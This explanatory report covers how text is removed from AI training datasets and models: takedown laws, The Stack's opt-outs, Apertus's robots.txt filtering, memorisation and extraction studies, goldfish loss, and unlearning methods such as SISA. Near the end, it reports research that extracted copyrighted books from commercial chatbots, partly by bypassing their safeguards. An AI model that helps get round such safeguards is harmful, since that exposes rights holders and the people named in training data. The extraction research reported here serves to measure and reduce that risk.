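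The FTC's first known step against particular companies was to send warning letters in May 2026 to 12 businesses whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The FTC wrote that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. It had also sent letters reminding major platforms of their duties, including the duty concerning identical copies, according to Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement*. The FTC's September notice, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), explains where to complain if a platform misses the deadline. The 12 warnings concerned missing procedures, so they did not settle how hard a platform must look for copies.

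### Do any of these laws cover training datasets?

Neither these laws nor the *Russmedia* judgment mentions training datasets. Some of the laws could still apply to a dataset through the site that hosts it. Hugging Face stores datasets that users upload and offers them to the public, so an EU authority could probably send it a one-hour order. The order would have to give the URL of a file that might contain thousands of unrelated documents, and the quickest way to comply would be to block the whole file. Common Crawl collects pages itself, so its releases seem to fall outside the regulation for the same reason as the Wayback Machine's crawled captures.

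The Take It Down Act could apply to a collection of image files on a site for user uploads. It would not cover a list of links such as LAION-5B, or a caption that names the person in a photo. English courts' power to order someone to stop distributing defamatory material is worded broadly enough to include a dataset, but it applies only after the defamed person has won in court.

These removal duties are less likely to cover a developer's private copy, because they apply to organisations that show material to other people or distribute it, and a company that trains a model on a stored file may do neither. The GDPR is the exception because it also regulates storage. If a private training set contained a European's intimate photo or a false advertisement about them, they would have to rely on an ordinary erasure request.

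## How datasets are corrected after release

The publisher of a training dataset can delete records and issue a new version, usually after someone finds their material and asks for its removal. The Stack, a dataset of computer code, is a well-documented example. A developer can also filter old captures retroactively, based on websites' current robots.txt refusals, without anyone having to request it. Apertus, the Swiss open model, is an example of this approach applied to text from the whole web.

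### The Stack's opt-out process

The Stack is a dataset of source code from public GitHub repositories. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released it in 2022 for training models that write programs. An owner who deletes a repository from GitHub has the same problem as the newspaper in the invented case, because the dataset still has a copy.

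To opt out of The Stack, a developer looks up their code in a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and then files a request on GitHub listing the repositories to exclude. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, staff confirm that the developer owns the repositories and then leave them out of the next version. BigCode stores the request so that the code does not return in a later version. The original procedure, described in *The Stack* (2022), could only remove all public repositories under a username, not individual ones.

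Few people have asked BigCode to remove their code from its dataset, The Stack. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on one of BigCode's early models, reports nine requests before the first cut-off date. They covered 299 repositories, but 161 of these were not in the dataset because they lacked a permissive licence, which lets others reuse code with few conditions. A year later, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations when it prepared the data for a larger model, StarCoder2. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), this took out 22,066 of roughly 650 million files. A malware scan removed more than twice as many. Most programmers may not mind being included, or may never have heard of The Stack.

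BigCode left unlicensed code out of the first version of The Stack but included it by default in the second, so people with unlicensed repositories then had to ask to be left out.

Only the owner of a repository can opt it out of The Stack. A contributor to the open-source project NixOS objected to having their work in the dataset in a forum thread titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, but had no authority to make a request for the organisation. Another forum user asked why anyone would publish under a licence that permits every use and then object to one. The man named in the arrest report is in a similar position with the newspaper, except that he didn't write the story or release it for others to use.

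### What downloaders agree to

Releasing a new version of a dataset does not change the copies people already have, so the terms in BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* require users to move to the most recent usable version. Downloaders must share an email address before they get access, and BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. Anyone who hosts a copy must impose the same terms on their own users.

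This comes close to Garg and colleagues' conditional standard, which relies on the recipients to handle deletions. Unlike Common Crawl, BigCode has an address for everyone who downloaded its files directly, but it cannot check whether they replaced their copies. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, put the number of downloads at 50,200 by May 2023.

The terms are also unclear about whether a developer who trained a model on an outdated version must retrain it from scratch, a question raised by a user called kiyono in *Queries for the latest usable version*. The terms require users to update "your own version of The Stack", which most naturally means the files. Under that reading, a company could comply fully by replacing its dataset and still sell the model it had trained on the old one.

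In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, another user, arborelia, complained that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 with the user's code in it, although according to the search tool the code was no longer in version 2.1. The user also complained that StarCoder2 had been trained on the older version. Nobody from BigCode confirmed or denied these claims in the thread. The complaint is plausible, because StarCoder2's developers stopped accepting opt-outs on 20 November 2023 and a later request could not have affected the training run.

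Corrections can be delayed even when everyone cooperates. BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months, and the cut-offs for its first two updates, in November 2022 and February 2023, roughly followed that schedule. The next cut-off was in November 2023, nine months later.

Derived datasets add to the delay. Some of the code used to train Apertus, released in September 2025, came from StarCoderData, which BigCode had made from the February 2023 version of The Stack. A programmer who opted out in 2024 was probably too late to have their code excluded from that part of the training data, even though Apertus's developers took more care over opt-outs than almost anyone else.

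### What a corrected version can reveal

Anyone who has both the old and new versions of a dataset can compare them and list what the publisher removed. This does little harm for most code, but some people opt out because they published a password by mistake, and the comparison would show others where to find it.

The danger is much greater for LAION-5B. Anyone who kept the original list could compare it with the repaired one and find the links to known abuse images that LAION had removed. LAION could hardly have left the links in, so a publisher in this position has to hope that the images themselves are gone by the time it releases the repaired list. It can also make the harmful links harder to identify by removing many harmless entries at the same time, much as Lethe hides real deletions among random absences.

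### How deleted code can return through an archive

BigCode collected the files for the first version of The Stack directly from GitHub. It compiled the names of 220.9 million repositories from a public log of GitHub activity, but could reach only 137.4 million. BigCode attributes the missing ones to deletion by their owners. Code deleted before BigCode tried to download it was therefore left out of the dataset, unless someone else had copied it.

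For the second version, BigCode switched to Software Heritage, which keeps repositories after their owners delete them. It took the most recently archived state of each GitHub repository as of September 2023, so a repository that disappeared from GitHub in 2021 could have entered the dataset two years later. For source code files, BigCode used only the latest revision of the main branch. This helps in the common case where a programmer publishes a password and removes it soon after. The dataset should have the corrected file, provided Software Heritage archived the repository again after the correction.

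The third version, from 2026, is again based on a crawl of GitHub, which ended on 7 August 2025. Repositories deleted before the crawler reached them should be missing. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a full corpus of code from 224 million repositories and warns users that the files may contain email addresses, credentials and other personal data. Hugging Face replaces these details with placeholders only in a smaller edition meant for training.

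The third version of The Stack also changes the effect of deleting a file from Software Heritage. The second version contained file identifiers, and users had to get the code from Software Heritage. If Software Heritage deleted a file, people who downloaded the dataset afterwards presumably could not get it, as with a dead image link in LAION-5B. The third version contains the code itself, which Hugging Face presents as a convenience because training can start as soon as the download finishes. As a result, only Hugging Face can remove a file from the dataset. It says it removes opted-out repositories before each patch release.

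### Copies in other repositories

BigCode acknowledged in *StarCoder* (2023) that its opt-out covers individual repositories and that copies of the same code elsewhere are hard to eliminate. Open-source licences allow such copies, and programmers often make them.

Removing duplicates makes the outcome of an opt-out request harder to predict. Suppose three repositories contain the same file and the owner of one opts out. If the publisher handles the request first, it drops that owner's copy and then keeps one of the other two. If it removes duplicates first, the request deletes the file completely when the remaining copy belongs to that owner, and changes nothing otherwise. StarCoder2's developers favoured copies from repositories with more stars and forks, which are rough measures of popularity, so a popular copy could easily be kept instead of the original.

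The third version of The Stack contains the information needed to find these copies. For each distinct file in the full corpus, it lists every repository that includes the file, and nearly identical files share a cluster number. Hugging Face could use this to extend one person's removal request to all the copies. That would be sensible for a leaked password but harder to justify for ordinary code, since the owner of another repository may have a valid licence to publish the file and no objection to its use in training.

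The same procedure would work for news stories. If a dataset's publisher had grouped near-duplicate pages, it could use a request about the arrest report to find the copies on both mirrors, so the man would not have to find them himself.

### How Apertus applies today's refusals to old crawls

Versioned removal depends on people discovering that they are in a dataset. Apertus's developers took a different approach, which Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, call consent "with hindsight". They started from FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2, two datasets made from Common Crawl releases going back to 2013, and proceeded as follows:

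1. They ranked web domains by how much text each had contributed, and chose the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They downloaded the robots.txt file of every chosen domain that was still reachable in January 2025.
3. They looked in each file for rules that blocked AI crawlers. Their list named the crawlers of eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl, and also included the asterisk that stands for all crawlers.
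4. If a site blocked at least one crawler on the list, they deleted its text from every release between 2013 and 2024.

If the invented newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2023 and was large enough to be on the list, this procedure would delete the 2018 to 2022 captures of the arrest report without the man having to ask anyone.

The rule in the last step is broad. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that, for English, 82% of the removed documents came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler, but only 64% came from sites that blocked Common Crawl's. A developer that honoured only refusals addressed to Common Crawl would therefore have kept roughly a third of the removed documents.

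The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English pages, shrank from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, and FineWeb-2 from 47 trillion to 45 trillion.

Under Apertus's filter, a domain's new owner can block crawlers and so remove the previous owner's text, the same weakness that made the Internet Archive give up retroactive filtering. This matters less for a training set than it did for the Archive, since people don't use training sets to read old newspapers. The opposite case is worse for the people named in old stories, because a new owner who allows crawlers undoes the newspaper's decision to block them.

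### Sites that cannot refuse

If Apertus's developers could not get a site's robots.txt file, they treated its text as usable. A site that has closed has no robots.txt file, so the filter cannot detect opt-outs by publishers that have taken down their whole site. Suppose the newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2023 and went out of business in 2024. By January 2025 its robots.txt file would have been gone, and the arrest report would have stayed in the dataset.

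Developers could use web archives to check whether a dead site had refused AI crawlers, and honour the last refusal on record. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) retrieved monthly robots.txt files from the Internet Archive, starting from 2016, to find out when large sites began blocking these crawlers. This method would not work for sites that never refused or that shut the Archive out. Fan and colleagues could not get the *Guardian*'s files this way.

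The developers also missed smaller sites, because they requested robots.txt files only for their top-ranked domains. A local newspaper ranked lower was presumably treated as willing to have its content used.

Deletion of a single page from a site that is still online is probably the most common case, and the filter was not designed for it. If the newspaper removed the arrest report in 2022 but never blocked AI crawlers, its robots.txt file would contain nothing about the report, and the filter would keep the old captures. To detect the deletion, a developer would have to request the page's own address. Doing this for every page would take far more requests, since Apertus's developers needed fewer than two million robots.txt files and FineWeb-2 alone has 4.6 billion documents. A developer could realistically check a sample or a sensitive category, such as crime reports, but would also discard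 pages that had only moved to a new address.

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, extended the method to images. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules considered for MINT-1T, a large dataset of web pages with their pictures. An allow-list would have kept only pages from domains in the robots.txt database built for FineWeb. It would have discarded about 96% of the dataset, because most pages came from domains whose preferences were not recorded there. The exclusion rule already used for text discards only pages from domains known to have refused, and it removed about 2%.

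The developers used the exclusion rule, and well over 90% of MINT-1T stayed in because no robots.txt file had been collected for the site, not because the site allowed AI crawlers. An allow-list would protect closed sites and small ones, but it would remove nearly the whole dataset. Much of that loss comes from using a database made for a different collection. Developers could reduce it considerably by requesting robots.txt files for MINT-1T's own domains.

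Even the exclusion rule can't be applied to some image datasets, because they record the address of the server that hosts a picture, or only the name of another dataset, and not the page where the picture appeared. Xu and colleagues decided against treating the hosting service as the owner and recorded these datasets as impossible to filter. That was the honest choice, since many of the résumés in CommonPool came from Bing and Pinterest servers, but it means an opt-out doesn't protect the people in those pictures.

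Opt-out records also become outdated. According to the public summary for Apertus 1.5, the text filter still used opt-outs made by January 2025. It therefore missed any site that first blocked AI crawlers that spring, even though the model was released a year and a half later.

### Republished text passes the filter

Fan and colleagues tested how much text from three well-known sites that had opted out remained after this kind of filtering. They applied the January 2025 opt-outs to FineWeb-Edu, then searched the filtered and unfiltered versions for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a page from each site.

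| Site | Matching documents before filtering | Matching documents after filtering | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

About 3,540 of every million documents overlapped with the *New York Times* before filtering, and about 2,670 did afterwards. The researchers read some of the remaining matches and found that many were republished *Times* articles. In one case, someone had copied a report about a quantum computing laboratory onto a personal blog. The blog didn't block crawlers, so the filter treated the article as the blog's own.

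The other two rows are weaker evidence. Medical Xpress republishes press releases and agency stories, so a match often meant that both sites had copied from the same university. Many of the Stack Exchange matches were passages that its users had quoted from elsewhere, including lines from Poe's "The Raven", so an opt-out by Stack Exchange should not apply to copies of them on other sites.

Two of the examples Fan and colleagues print came from pages they marked as unavailable. One page had quoted a *Times* opinion article, and the other had carried an Associated Press story about the first coronavirus cases in Wuhan. The text of both was still in the filtered dataset, even though its makers had fully complied with robots.txt files.

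The filter should also miss captures in a web archive, because their addresses are on the archive's domain. This is an inference, since neither Fan and colleagues nor Apertus's developers report testing it. A careful developer could fix this fairly easily, because each capture's address contains the original address, which a program can read. Mirrors are harder to find because their addresses don't identify the source, so a developer has to search for near-duplicate text.

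Apertus's developers also used a program to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders in text from every site. The program did not search for names, so a mirror's copy of the arrest report would still identify the man.

### What the filter costs a model

Fan and colleagues found that retroactive filtering made no real difference to model performance, which matters because developers might resist filtering if it made their models much worse. They trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, for 100 billion tokens each. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the filtered model averaged 42.8% and the unfiltered one 42.5%.

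The researchers then removed another 1,158 news sites, about 4% of the remaining tokens, to see what would happen if the whole news industry refused. The average score was 42.6%. Scores did not drop even on questions about politics and recent events, which the researchers attributed to republishing and to other sources that report the same facts. Filtering has little effect on performance partly because so much of the removed content remains in other copies. That makes the finding less encouraging for the man in the arrest report, who needs those copies removed too.

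The filtered model did worse on questions that drew on facts from tables and lists, and on questions that used false statements written to mislead a model.

Among specialist subjects, excluding blocked pages caused the clearest loss in medicine. The researchers took a model trained on filtered data and continued its training with or without the blocked pages from one subject. After a total of 1.7 trillion tokens, restoring medical sites such as WebMD and the JAMA Network raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of claims about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news pages, or mathematics and science pages, had no consistent effect on tests of those subjects.

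These gains are small, and in a shorter run the biomedical score fell slightly. The medical sites also had about ten times as much text as the news sites, so the comparison doesn't show that a medical page is worth more than a news page. It is still plausible that medicine would suffer first, because a few large publishers hold much of the best material and a blog is less likely to copy a clinical study than a story about Google.

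The main uncertainty is how filtering affects larger models. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in *Times* articles, with four options each. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, when guessing would give 25%. Models this small had learned very little from the *Times*, so removing its articles could make little difference. A larger model retains more of its training data, so its score might drop more without the blocked articles. Apertus's largest model has 70 billion parameters and performs well for an open model, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so its scores don't show how much the filter affected its performance.

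## How a trained model retains text that was removed

Correcting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Whether anyone can extract removed text, such as an arrest report, from that model depends largely on how many copies of the text were in the training data.

### Memorisation and extraction

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) distinguish memorisation from extraction. Memorisation is an imprint that training leaves in the model's weights, and extraction is getting the text out by prompting the model.

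*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage as extractable if the model, always choosing the most probable next token, produces it exactly when given the words that came before it in the training data. Suppose the training data includes "My phone number is 555-6789". If the prompt "My phone number is" makes the model produce "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

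The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). This is a demanding test because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_{50}\mid \text{prompt})=\prod_{t=1}^{50}P(x_t\mid \text{prompt},x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

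Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. If every correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it is about 61%. A model therefore reproduces a long passage reliably only if it assigns a probability close to 100% to nearly every correct token.

### Reciting a page or stating a fact

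A chatbot that tells an employer that the man in the invented case was arrested for burglary in 2018 harms him as much as one that reproduces the newspaper's sentence word for word. An employer is also much more likely to ask about him by name than to type the first 50 tokens of a deleted article.

Extraction tests don't measure this kind of knowledge. *Priced Guidance* (2026) describes a test that comes closer. Researchers gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 scientific papers and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. A second model scored whether the answers matched the paper in meaning, regardless of wording. Scores were high for papers up to November 2025 and dropped sharply for later ones, which suggests that the answers could not be guessed from the titles alone. The papers were popular, so many other pages had probably discussed them, which is less likely for a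 local arrest.

A model can also recognise something without recalling a particular detail about it. *PaperScorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 recognised many of the papers in one test but could not recall whether a conference had accepted them. A chatbot might similarly connect the man's name with a burglary but get the outcome wrong.

Facts are harder to remove from training data than sentences because a model can learn the same fact from any article about an event, however it is worded. Fan and colleagues partly explained the small effect of removing news sites this way. If a second local paper also covered the arrest, deleting every copy of the first paper's story could leave the fact in the model.

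### How the number of copies affects recall

Two studies from 2022 established how much repetition matters for memorisation. Their models are tiny by current standards, but later work finds the same pattern. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition one of the clearest predictors of memorisation, and *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the memorisation in its experiments to duplicates.

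Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family, open models with up to 6 billion parameters, on passages from their training data. They grouped the passages by how often each occurred, from twice to about 900 times. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages that the models could complete by roughly the same amount. Given 150 tokens of context, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. It rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times.

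A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of test passages completed by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so someone checking whether a model has retained a page could easily miss it by using a short prompt.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models write freely instead of prompting them with training text. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data came out about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Since 1,000 is 10 cubed, a rough rule is

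$$\frac{\text{rate with } d \text{ copies}}{\text{rate with one copy}}\approx d^{3}$$

Suppose the dataset contains three copies of the arrest report, one from the newspaper and one from each mirror. By this rule, a model would produce the report about 27 times as often as it would with a single copy. If the crawler captured the newspaper's page in three different months, there would be five copies, and the model would produce the report about 125 times as often. That may still be very rare, because the single-copy rate is so low. But removing the two mirrors' copies from those five would cut the rate to about a fifth, so finding the mirrors is worth the effort even if the newspaper's own captures stay in the data.

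How much text a model retains varies a lot between models. T5, a Google model that fills in missing words, correctly filled the gaps in only 3.5% of passages that had 100 copies in its training data. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on deduplicated data. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model retained less of the test text than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. The researchers could not tell whether deduplication or other differences in the data caused this.

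### Near-duplicates count as well

Mirrors often change a page slightly, by adding a headline or correcting a spelling. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much altered copies add to memorisation. The researchers wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, made altered versions of each and trained four small open models on them. They used membership inference to measure how strongly each model had memorised the original passages, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

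A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect. Inserting one random word after every 20 tokens only reduced the effect to 0.83 times that of an exact copy. If each mirror had changed a tenth of the arrest report, the newspaper's version and the two mirrors together would have about the same effect as 2.3 exact copies.

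Altered copies helped a model recite the original mainly because they shared its words, rather than its meaning. Replacing words with others that made sense in context made a copy only slightly more effective than replacing them at random. A full rewrite of the arrest report would therefore do little to help a model recite the original, though it could still teach the model that the arrest happened.

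When a newspaper replaces a name with an X, as *Le Soir* had to, later captures of the anonymised article still reinforce a model's memory of the surrounding sentences. If the same dataset includes an older capture with the name, the model can learn the story from all the copies and the name from the older one. Nobody seems to have tested this with news articles, but it follows from the experiment's results with altered copies.

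Deduplication often misses altered copies. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a large dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage that still had 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed in at most a tenth of their tokens.

### Completing text that is not in the data

If a developer deletes a passage from the training data and trains a new model from scratch, the new model may still produce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and collected the 50-token passages it could complete. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained again. The second model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly overlapped with the originals, the figure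 fell to about 1%.

Most of the surviving passages had near-duplicates in the data or followed an obvious pattern, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on a newer model and reports that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which appears in slightly different forms across the web.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object that such results don't make extraction unreliable as evidence of memorisation, because text with near-duplicates in the data was never really absent. Liu and colleagues also found that near-duplicates explained many of their cases, so the two groups disagree less than it appears. On either view, someone who requests removal of the arrest report may still find the story in the output of a fully retrained model if the developer deleted only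 exact matches.

### What larger models reproduce

Cooper and colleagues also showed that short matches can be misleading. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had seen in training with 5,000 from entries written after its training data ended. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the older passages for 10 tokens, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was prediction. The standard test, which uses 50-token continuations, extracted 0.74% of the older passages, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%, even though the model is much larger than GPT-Neo and Wikipedia is one of the most copied sites on the web.

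*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some famous books ten times more than the researchers' worst-case estimates. Cooper and colleagues later compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that could not have been in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. For 68.5% of the older book, the model gave the text a higher probability than it gave any comparable passage in the newer one. The researchers counted this as evidence of memorisation.

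Much of that text is practically impossible to extract. If a passage has probability *p* of appearing in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For some of the memorised passages, *p* was far below one in a billion billion. At a thousand attempts per second, producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would typically take longer than the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% allowing small differences. A model's weights can therefore contain traces of a deleted page that the model is so unlikely to output that no employer would see them.

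Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In their most successful runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for the other two. Most of their attempts on other books recovered less than 10%. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that training commercial models further can restore verbatim recall of books, so a model that refuses to recite a text may still have it in its weights.

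These companies have since released newer models. The books were also popular, and the researchers had mostly chosen them because Llama had memorised them, so the results indicate little about what happens to a local news story.

### Is a page seen once likely to be recalled?

A model is unlikely to reproduce a page that occurred once in its training data. Carlini and colleagues found that their models rarely memorised such text, and Kandpal and colleagues found that theirs very rarely generated it. Banaei and colleagues' membership tests showed that training on a page once does leave a trace, but this small rise in the probability of each word is far from enough to reproduce an article.

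Extra copies of a removed text in the training data would most increase the chance that a model reproduces it. Training on the same data more than once has a similar effect. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often the model reproduced training text. The main uncertainty is model size. Carlini and colleagues expected models hundreds of times larger than theirs to memorise many passages with only a handful of copies, but commercial developers rarely publish the data needed to check this.

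How well a model retains a text may also depend on when the text appears in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorisation in a small open model happened early in training. Apertus's developers saw stronger recall of passages they had added early, but the early and late passages came from different books, which could explain the difference.

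### Preventing memorisation during training

Deduplication is the simplest precaution. Kandpal and colleagues compared a model trained on C4 with one trained on a deduplicated version, and the second reproduced about 20 times less training text. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, deduplication cut recall from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, presumably because it missed some copies.

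With differential privacy, the developer limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. This mathematically guarantees that including an example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, or about 2.7 when ε is 1. But if each page counts as one example, five copies of the arrest report raise that limit to *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. Carlini and colleagues add that the method is expensive, slows training and generally produces worse models.

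Apertus's developers used a cheaper method called the goldfish loss. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L}G_i\log P_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th of *L* tokens, θ is the model's weights, *G*<sub>i</sub> is 0 for a token that training skips and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still reads a skipped token as context for later words, but it isn't trained to produce that token. When it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict the token at each gap without that training, and a wrong prediction can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

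Apertus's training program skips 2% of tokens when computing the loss. It chooses them by hashing the 50 preceding tokens, so it skips the same tokens in every identical copy of a text. If it chose at random each time, the model could learn a token skipped in one copy from another copy.

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added passages from Project Gutenberg books to the training data between 1 and 128 times. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model 500 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. The overlap score is the share of the original's tokens that also appear in the model's text in the same order, not necessarily side by side.

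| Times in training data | Overlap score | Longest unbroken match, as share of passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.184 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 0.183 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 0.185 | 1.1% |
| 128 | 0.188 | 1.3% |

Even after 128 repetitions, the longest match averaged only six or seven tokens. The model often got stuck repeating itself in this test, which could have kept the matches short, but their length stayed just as flat when the model was set to choose words more randomly.

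The method failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, all from widely copied works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. Other websites had the same text with different line breaks, which changed the hash and so changed which words training skipped. A mirror of the arrest report could cause the same problem. One changed word would affect which words are skipped only for the next 50 tokens, but a different layout could affect this throughout the report.

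The goldfish loss also protects long passages better than single sentences. If training skips 2% of tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a two-thirds chance of containing no skipped tokens, and one sentence is enough to contain both the man's name and what police arrested him for.

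## Whether unlearning can carry out a removal after training

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain text had never been in its training data. If this worked reliably, a developer could act on a request about the arrest report and keep the rest of the model. Exact methods exist, but they take too much computation to repeat for every request on a commercial-scale language model. Methods that need less computation mostly make a model less likely to give particular answers, and it is hard to tell how much of the text's influence remains.

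### What unlearning has to achieve

Researchers call the text they want to remove the "forget set" and the rest of the training data the "retain set". They judge an unlearned model against one trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Even two models trained on the same data differ, because training starts from random weights and usually goes through the text in random order. An unlearned model therefore can't match a retrained one number for number. The formal definition instead compares how often the two procedures would produce a model of any given kind. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a widely used version with two tolerances, ε and δ:

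$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in S]+\delta$$

Here *U* is the model that unlearning produces, *R* is the model that retraining produces, and *S* is any set of possible models. The tolerance ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference.

Suppose *S* contains every model that gives the man's name when asked who broke into the shop. Retraining might produce such a model 2% of the time, because some models guess a common name. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, unlearning may produce one at most 2.3% of the time. The other inequality limits the opposite error, in which an unlearned model avoids a subject that a retrained model would discuss normally.

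Unlearning is exact if both tolerances are zero. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which analyses a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, fixes δ at a small value and compares methods by their ε. But for large language models, researchers rarely have a proof that a method meets a given tolerance. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), such proofs exist for simpler models and for models whose developers altered the training process in advance, but most current research relies on experiments.

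The definition of unlearning follows the same idea as Garg and colleagues' strict test for data collectors, which compares the real world with one where the collector never received the data. Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee, but a weaker one for this purpose. It limits how much each page can influence the model, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that this limit can't be zero, because a model that no page could influence would learn nothing.

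Nobody can confirm a removal by inspecting a model's weights. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that training on the same data can produce different weights, and training on different data can produce the same weights. Evidence of the removal therefore has to come from the procedure the developer followed. The man in the invented case would have to trust the developer's account of that procedure, unless a regulator audited it.

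### Retraining and SISA

The simplest exact method is to delete the arrest report from the training files and train again. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but says it takes far too much computing power for modern language models. A developer can use less computing power per request by collecting many requests and retraining once, but the people who asked first then wait longest.

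Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper exact method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer has to adopt it before training:

1. It divides the training data into parts called shards and puts each document in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the weights before adding each new slice.
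4. When the system is in use, every model makes a prediction and the majority wins.

To remove a document, the developer finds its shard, restores the weights it saved before adding the document's slice, and continues training without the document. The other models were not trained on the document, so they don't change.

With 20 shards, one request means retraining one model on about 5% of the data. Saving the weights between slices reduces that work by up to a third on average. If the developer collects several requests and they fall on shards at random, each request has a 95% chance of missing any given shard. The expected number of shards to retrain after *K* requests is

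$$20\times\left(1-0.95^{K}\right)$$

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Sharding saves very little retraining when 50 requests are handled together. Bourtoule and colleagues found that it stops helping when the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards. Handling the 50 requests one at a time would be worse, because the developer would retrain a shard 50 times, which is as much work as training the whole system two and a half times.

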